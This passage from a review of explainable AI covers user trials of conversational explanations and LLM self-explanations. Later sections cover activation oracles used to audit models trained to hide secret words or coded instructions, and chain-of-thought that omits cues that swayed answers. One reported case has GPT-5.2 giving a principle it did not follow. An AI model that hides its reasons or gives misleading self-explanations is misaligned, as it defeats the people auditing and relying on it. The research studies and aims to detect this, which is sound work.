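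The study is too small to rule out modest differences in understanding. Its explanations were mock-ups, and participants had only about two minutes to explore each one, so the study is better evidence about interface design than about what people learn from using the explanations.

### Loan decisions with fallible advice

The largest of these trials to test decisions involved 306 people and loan applications. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked participants to judge whether each of ten applicants was creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI system's recommendation. The researchers had selected the cases so that the AI was right on seven. They compared five groups of 61 or 62 people:

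- One group received only the recommendation.
- A dashboard group could also open five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, counterfactuals and "what if" predictions.
- A scripted chat offered the same five kinds through buttons and menus.
- An "evaluative" chat also compared the model's reasons with the three features that the participant had considered most important.
- A chat based on GPT-4 let participants type any question, and used the same explanation methods to answer.

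The last two columns of the table are calculated from average accuracy and average agreement with the AI, and are correct to within about 0.05.

| Group | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI | RAIR | RSR | Correct advice rejected (of 7) | Wrong advice rejected (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62% | 74% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 1.70 | 0.90 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
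| Scripted chat | 67% | 89% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Evaluative chat | 64% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 89% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Every kind of explanation made people agree with the AI more often, whether the AI was right or wrong. Compared with people who saw only the recommendation, the GPT-4 group rejected 0.8 fewer correct recommendations and 0.7 fewer wrong ones. These two effects almost cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Every group scored below the 70% it would have achieved by always following the AI.

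Over-reliance was therefore not harmful in this experiment, but it could be elsewhere. If a lender employs loan officers specifically to catch the model's mistakes, a tool that reduces the average number they catch from 0.9 to 0.2 out of three defeats that purpose.

RSR was significantly lower in all four explanation groups than in the group without explanations. The GPT-4 chat group also had significantly lower RSR than the dashboard group, but not significantly lower than the other two chat groups. Each person's RSR comes from at most three decisions, because the AI made only three mistakes.

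The paper's tests do not support its abstract's claim that conversation improved understanding. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two scripted chats. On an objective measure, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other three explanation groups. The gains in trust were also limited. On one of three trust scales, which covers how understandable and predictable the system seems, the dashboard and the scripted chats scored higher than the recommendation alone, but neither chat scored significantly higher than the dashboard.

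*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 57 people checked alerts about attacks on drones. It reports the same pattern of over-reliance as He and colleagues, but it should not count as a replication. Despite a different task and far fewer participants, its averages, standard deviations and test statistics for agreement, switching, RAIR and RSR match theirs to the last digit, which would almost never happen with independent data.

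### Did fluent answers inflate confidence?

He and colleagues suggest that over-reliance came from an illusion of explanatory depth, and that GPT-4's fluent answers strengthened the illusion. Unlike Chromik and colleagues, they did not measure the illusion directly.

Some of their data fit this account. People who felt that the explanations had improved their understanding of the important features were less likely to stick to a correct answer when the AI was wrong (a correlation of −0.29 with RSR). But the correlation was almost the same (−0.30) for the objective measure of understanding, which an illusion of understanding cannot easily explain.

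How He and colleagues measured objective understanding may explain this. They compared the three features a participant considered most important with the ranking from SHAP. A participant with a high score relied on much the same features as the model, and is therefore likely to repeat its mistakes.

The GPT-4 group had the lowest objective scores but agreed with the AI as often as any other group. They seem to have accepted its recommendations without adopting its reasons, as one would expect if fluent answers persuaded them. However, their confidence in their decisions was not significantly higher than in the other groups, and on average it rose during the first tasks and then fell.

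There are at least four other possible explanations:

- Fatigue. The GPT-4 group took 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for the dashboard group. The basic payment was £4, based on an estimate of 30 minutes, so some people may have accepted the AI's answer to finish sooner.
- Requests for a verdict. Some participants asked the chatbot directly whether it thought an applicant was creditworthy. If it repeated the AI's recommendation, they may have taken this as a second opinion.
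- Different information. GPT-4 users opened plots of a feature's general effect an average of 3.6 times, compared with 13.5 times in the scripted chat. They made more use of SHAP values, counterfactuals and "what if" predictions, which concern a single applicant.
- Recruitment. The researchers added the GPT-4 group later as a follow-up that was not part of their preregistered plan, so its members may have differed from the other participants.

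A trial could isolate the effect of fluency by giving one group results in polished prose and another group the same results as bare figures, then measuring confidence and reliance in each group. Until someone runs such a trial, inflated confidence is a plausible but unproven explanation for what happened in the GPT-4 group.

### Correcting a flawed model

People can also learn to improve on a model's predictions. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained a generalised additive model to predict hourly bike rentals, deliberately using too little data. One of the model's implausible patterns was that strong wind increased demand. All 42 participants could see the model's curves.

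In the learning phase, participants predicted rentals for 16 cases and received feedback on each. The prediction model was accurate on eight cases and poor on the other eight. Half of the participants could question a language-model assistant with access to the prediction model, and the other half had a written guide that answered common questions about the curves. Participants then predicted rentals for new cases without help or feedback, and these predictions determined their bonus.

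| | Conversation | Written guide | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (rentals) | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 (the model) |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Questions about its errors answered correctly | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

Participants' average error was 99.3 rentals overall, significantly lower than the model's. No difference between the conversation and the written guide was significant.

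The study had no group without help, so we cannot credit either kind of help for the improvement over the model. Participants may have learned from the feedback, or already known that few people cycle in a strong wind. They also had good reason to be sceptical of the model's predictions, because the researchers had told them it was imperfect and half of the practice cases confirmed this.

Kruschel and colleagues found no difference between the conversation and the guide, but their trial is too small to show that the two are equally good. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 10 rentals in favour of the conversation to about 15 in favour of the guide. An advantage of 10 rentals would be almost half of the participants' whole improvement over the model. The researchers do not expect a much larger sample to change the result, but the width of this interval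 makes that less certain. Participants also made only modest use of either kind of help.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the four trials that tested people's knowledge or decisions.

| Trial | What the comparison group received | Model errors | Help during the final test | Effect of conversation or chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The same explanation, with nobody to ask | Not part of the test | No chat | Better choice of classifier |
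| Mindlin and colleagues | The same explanations in one report | Copying them was correct | None | Better prediction of the model |
| He and colleagues | A dashboard with the same methods | 3 of 10 recommendations | Available throughout | No gain in accuracy, lower RSR with GPT-4 |
| Kruschel and colleagues | A written guide | Large errors on half of the practice cases | No assistant or guide | No detectable difference |

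The measured benefit of follow-up questions depends heavily on the comparison group. Zhang and colleagues compared conversation with rereading, which doesn't clear up a reader's confusion. The written guide used by Kruschel and colleagues already answered questions that people had asked in a pretest, so the assistant had less to add. Mindlin and colleagues found a benefit even though both groups had the same information, possibly because choosing one question at a time made people think harder or because the full report was too much to take in.

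The two studies also define a correct answer differently. Mindlin and colleagues asked participants what the model would predict, so those who copied its mistakes scored well. Participants in the study by He and colleagues judged whether an applicant was really creditworthy, so they would lose points by copying the AI in the three cases where it was wrong. An explanation that teaches people to answer as the model does can therefore improve their understanding of it while weakening their ability to catch its errors.

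How much people used the help also matters. The study by He and colleagues required participants in the chat groups to view at least two kinds of explanation in each conversation, while Kruschel and colleagues made the assistant optional. When participants make little use of an assistant, a null result is better evidence of whether people will start a conversation than of what they would gain from one.

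A trial measures how people act with a tool if they can use it during the test, and what they have learned if they cannot. Participants in the study by He and colleagues could use the chatbot during the test, so the results do not show how well they would have judged applications after it was gone.

The conversations also differed in content. In the 316-person trial by Xuan and colleagues, the chatbot told people what their explanation could not show, and they did better in a test without it. The evaluative chat in the loan trial by He and colleagues instead showed people where their reasons differed from the model's. This was meant to encourage critical thinking, but when the advice was wrong, users kept their correct answers about as rarely as users of the ordinary scripted chat.

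## Questioning a language model about its own behaviour

The chatbots in the loan trials answered questions about a separate credit model. If the lender used a language model to decide on applications, an applicant could question that model directly. Its reply would be a self-explanation, a model's own account of its output.

Suppose the language model's decisions happen to match the loan formula. The refused applicant asks why, and the model replies that their debt is too high for their income. This is a real cause of the low score, but the applicant would probably expect to get the loan after paying off the debt, and their score would still be too low.

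### Why a fluent answer can misdescribe the computation

A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, and nothing forces the explanation to match the computation behind the decision. The model has learned from human writing which reasons people give for refusing a loan, so it can produce a convincing reason whether or not that reason affected its output. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to native speakers, who form sentences fluently but struggle to teach the rules they follow.

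Researchers can expose a mismatch between a model's written reasoning and what decided its answer by adding a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. The six cues used in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) changed the answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 35% of the time on average. If a cue changes the answer but the written reasoning discusses only the subject of the question, a reader cannot tell that the cue decided the answer.

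### Predicting the answer to a changed input

Counterfactual simulatability is the extent to which an explanation helps someone predict how the model would answer a changed version of the input. Testing it requires only the model's outputs, so researchers do not need to know what the true explanation is. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the test in four steps:

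1. A model answers a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer but not the explanation. It predicts how the first model would answer a similar question.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation in view.
4. The first model answers the similar question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

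Their measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, they gain 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, and the NSG is 33%. A negative value means the explanations mislead more than they help.

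Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and the two questions in a pair differed in at most two features. Five language models tried to predict the tested models' answers. Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, with a normalized simulatability gain (NSG) between 11.0% and 36.5%. The average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

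Some of the shortfall arises because models sometimes answer the same question differently, which no explanation could predict. For Qwen3-32B, knowing the model's most likely answers perfectly would have given an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from its explanations.

The researchers also checked whether the explanations contained anything that only the model itself could have supplied. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

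| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better than the borrowed ones in every model family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own decision criteria. But the borrowed explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from sensible reasons that another capable model can also give, such as that high blood sugar is a sign of diabetes.

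The predictors in that study were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026) also tested people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* and found that GPT-4's explanations helped them predict its answers to changed yes-or-no questions. Two language-model judges also improved, the weaker by about 31 percentage points and the stronger by about 15. These gains probably overstate the improvement in understanding. The judges could decline to guess, and without explanations the weaker one scored 40.5% on one set of questions, below the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that declining counted as an error, so some of the gain may come from guessing more often.

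How much an explanation can help also depends on how researchers change the question. When Hong and Roth added background facts to the question, the stronger judge was right 62.7% of the time without an explanation, which left less room for an explanation to improve its accuracy.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Explanations that help on average can still be badly wrong in individual cases. Mayne and colleagues counted how often all five predictors were wrong after reading an explanation. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model and between 5.8% and 8.8% for six proprietary models.

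In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that the failures mainly reflect the difficulty of describing how a model uses the relevant features. The example above might suggest that models conceal socially sensitive reasons, but the wider results mostly do not. When predicting incomes, models were more likely to give misleading explanations if education or occupation changed between the two questions, but not if sex, race or age did. The tests gave the models no clear incentive to misreport, so the results may not hold for a model that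 has one.

A loan applicant receives a single explanation and cannot tell whether it is misleading unless someone runs a changed application through the model.

### Asking for a counterfactual

A language model can also write its own counterfactual explanation. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to classify a text, edit it as little as possible so that their own answer would change, and then classify the edited text. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

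In one version of the test, the model first had to identify the main reasons for its original answer. Its edits then became smaller and fell more often on the passages that human annotators had marked as important, but they reversed the model's answer less often. The extra step made the explanations look better to people but describe the model less accurately.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports less encouraging results. There was a trade-off between reversing the decision and keeping the change small, and models tended to give trivial counterfactuals, which reversed the decision with a much larger change than necessary. For the loan applicant, an income of 200 would be a trivial answer. An income of 45 is a much smaller change, but the applicant would score only 37 and still be rejected. A useful answer would be 58, the lowest income that leads to approval if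 nothing else changes. The models did not try to predict their own response to the changed input before answering, and instructing them to do so did not significantly improve the results.

The way Kalyvas and colleagues measure the size of an edit makes the two studies easier to reconcile. They compare the wording and overall meaning of the two texts, not how far each text is from the point where the decision changes. Replacing "wonderful" with "terrible" in a film review changes only one word but takes the review far past that point.

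### Training models to give more faithful reasons

Hase and Potts tried to improve self-explanations through training that rewards written reasoning if a second model can use it to predict the first model's answers to changed inputs. If the reasoning fails this test because it leaves out a cue, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence and then trains on the new version.

They measured how well another language model, the monitor, could tell from the reasoning whether a cue had changed the answer. The score is the geometric mean of two rates: the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags and the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores zero. Training raised the score by about 35 points.

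Prediction accuracy improved much less, by about 2 points, for more general changes, such as asking the same question about a different substance. The improvement also did not carry over to cues that count against an answer instead of for one. This suggests that the models mainly learned to report a familiar type of influence. They could also keep following the cues, because Hase and Potts rewarded accurate reporting, not better decisions.

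### How an activation oracle works

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the internal state of another model. As a language model processes a token, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give these numbers to the oracle as follows:

1. Run the model under study on a prompt and record its activations at one layer.
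2. Write a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, a placeholder token for each recorded list, and a question in ordinary language.
3. After the oracle's second layer, add the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

Step 3 uses the formula

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

where h is the oracle's own list at a placeholder, v is the recorded one, and |h| and |v| are their lengths as vectors. If h is (0, 5) and v is (6, 8), then v has a length of 10 and a direction of (0.6, 0.8). The oracle's own length is 5, so the formula adds (3, 4), and the result is (3, 9). The scaling gives every recorded list the same weight as the oracle's own activations, however large its numbers are.

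The oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trained weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about one million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions a model had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the recorded ones. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

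Oracles were then tested on models with hidden knowledge. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. In another test, models had to follow a coded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. Oracles matched or beat the earlier internal methods on all four tasks, and the best method of any kind on three.

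An oracle can therefore recover some information that a model does not give when asked. But it was wrong about the secret word four times out of five, and its wrong answers read much like its right ones. Karvonen and colleagues also note that an oracle's answer does not show what mechanism produced the model's behaviour.

### Vague answers and text inversion

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the published oracles often gave answers too vague to disprove, and confidently invented details when pressed. It also found a simpler explanation for many apparent successes, which it calls text inversion, where an oracle reconstructs the text around an activation and answers from that. An oracle can do this because much of its training consists of predicting nearby words.

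Suppose an oracle receives the model's activations on the applicant's file and answers that the model is considering the applicant's debt. This may be true, or the oracle may only have reconstructed a sentence about debt from the file. The secret-word test avoids this problem because the word never appears in the text.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reply in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that some of the poor results came from how researchers scored the answers. In a test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, an oracle was right only 50% of the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But the probability it gave to "Yes" was still higher for a true case than for a false one in 83% of comparisons.

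They also wrote new training questions about later parts of a model's reasoning, chosen so that the earlier text would not reveal the answers. Together with several other changes, this raised the oracle's score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance level. They still describe hallucinations as frequent, and note that in many settings people can learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

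### Knowing when an oracle is right

An oracle that is often wrong could still be useful if it came with a reliable measure of confidence. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways to produce such a score, using four oracles and 6,000 samples of the secret-word task for each.

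The table covers three ways to measure the oracle's confidence. In the first, the oracle writes a number from 0 to 100. In the second, it answers the same question 20 times, and the score is how often the most common answer comes up. In the third, forced choice, it is given the 20 possible words, and the probabilities it assigns to them are compared. The last three columns show how often a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance.

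| Oracle | Right, free answer | Right, forced choice | Written number | Agreement over 20 answers | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 52% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 40% | 85% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 50% | 72% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 53% | 89% | 96% |

The written number was uninformative, because the Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, although 78% of its answers were wrong. Forced choice worked best. It also produced more right answers, because the oracles often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password" when they answered freely. But forced choice requires a list of candidate answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown hidden objective does not have.

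Checking whether repeated answers agree does not require a list. In a similar test by Bauer and colleagues, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but this excluded about four fifths of the cases.

### Words an oracle learns not to report

Repeated sampling cannot help if an oracle has learned to leave something out. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models that were already hiding a word, such as "leaf" or "moon". In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model, before it learned to hide anything, found the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word.

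The oracle still carried information about the hidden word. A simple classifier could identify the word from the oracle's own activations, and undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers made the word more likely to appear in the answer again. One plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training but was never part of a correct answer.

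The experiment covered five words and one 8-billion-parameter model, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the secret. Still, the results suggest that an auditor should train the oracle on a version of the model from before the unwanted behaviour appeared. Such a version may not exist if the behaviour developed during the model's original training.

### A model that teaches the user

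Self-explanations and oracles usually depend on a person asking a question. Kim and colleagues propose agentic interpretability, in which a model actively helps a person understand it over several turns. The model would track what the person knows and misunderstands, and use this to decide what to explain next. The person would also form a better picture of the model. If the loan applicant asked how to open more credit accounts, for example, the model could recognise that the applicant had misread a Shapley value and correct the mistake without being asked.

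The proposal's examples are hypothetical. In one, a chess program finds out what a player already understands and then teaches a concept slightly beyond it. In another, researchers question a model while they alter its internal connections, and compare its answers with the effects they observe. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether people can predict the model's behaviour on new cases after such a conversation. They accept that a conversation may miss important behaviour. For high-stakes uses where the model might be deceptive, they recommend methods that inspect its internals.

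In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) object that the user's questions become part of the method, so the explanation depends on how the conversation goes. Two applicants with identical figures could get different explanations of the same model. Researchers would find it hard to reproduce either conversation, compare the method with another, or work out what caused a good result. Zhu and colleagues add that the model's reasons can be persuasive without reflecting its computation.

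Kim and colleagues acknowledge the problem of reproducibility and suggest that the model write a summary at the end, which other people could check and discuss. A summary would give a regulator something to read, but it would not make the conversation repeatable, and it would preserve any false explanation the model had given. It would be more useful if it included predictions that others could test, for instance that the model would refuse this applicant even without any debt.

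### Which limits remain

The table compares these approaches with the static techniques.

| Limit of static explanations | Self-explanation | Activation oracle | Agentic interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody else chooses the question | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it |
| The user must know which method to run | Removes it | Keeps it, since someone must choose which activations to record | Removes it |
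| The result ignores what the user knows | Removes it in part, if the user tells the model | Keeps it | Would remove it if the proposal works |
| The result depends on settings the user may not see | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it and adds the course of the conversation |
| The result may misdescribe the model | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

Hidden settings can affect an oracle's answers as much as the choice of reference person affects Shapley values. When Torrielli and colleagues took activations from halfway through Qwen3.6-27B, the model's oracle was right 6% of the time, compared with 41% when they took them from three quarters of the way through. The wording of the request similarly affects self-explanations, as the experiment with reasons before counterfactuals showed.

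Answers from free questioning can also be harder to check than the results of static techniques. Once the lender has fixed the reference person, anyone with the loan formula can recalculate the Shapley value for the applicant's accounts. A language model will also give a number if the applicant asks how many points they lost because of their accounts, but that number may not come from a calculation that anyone can repeat.
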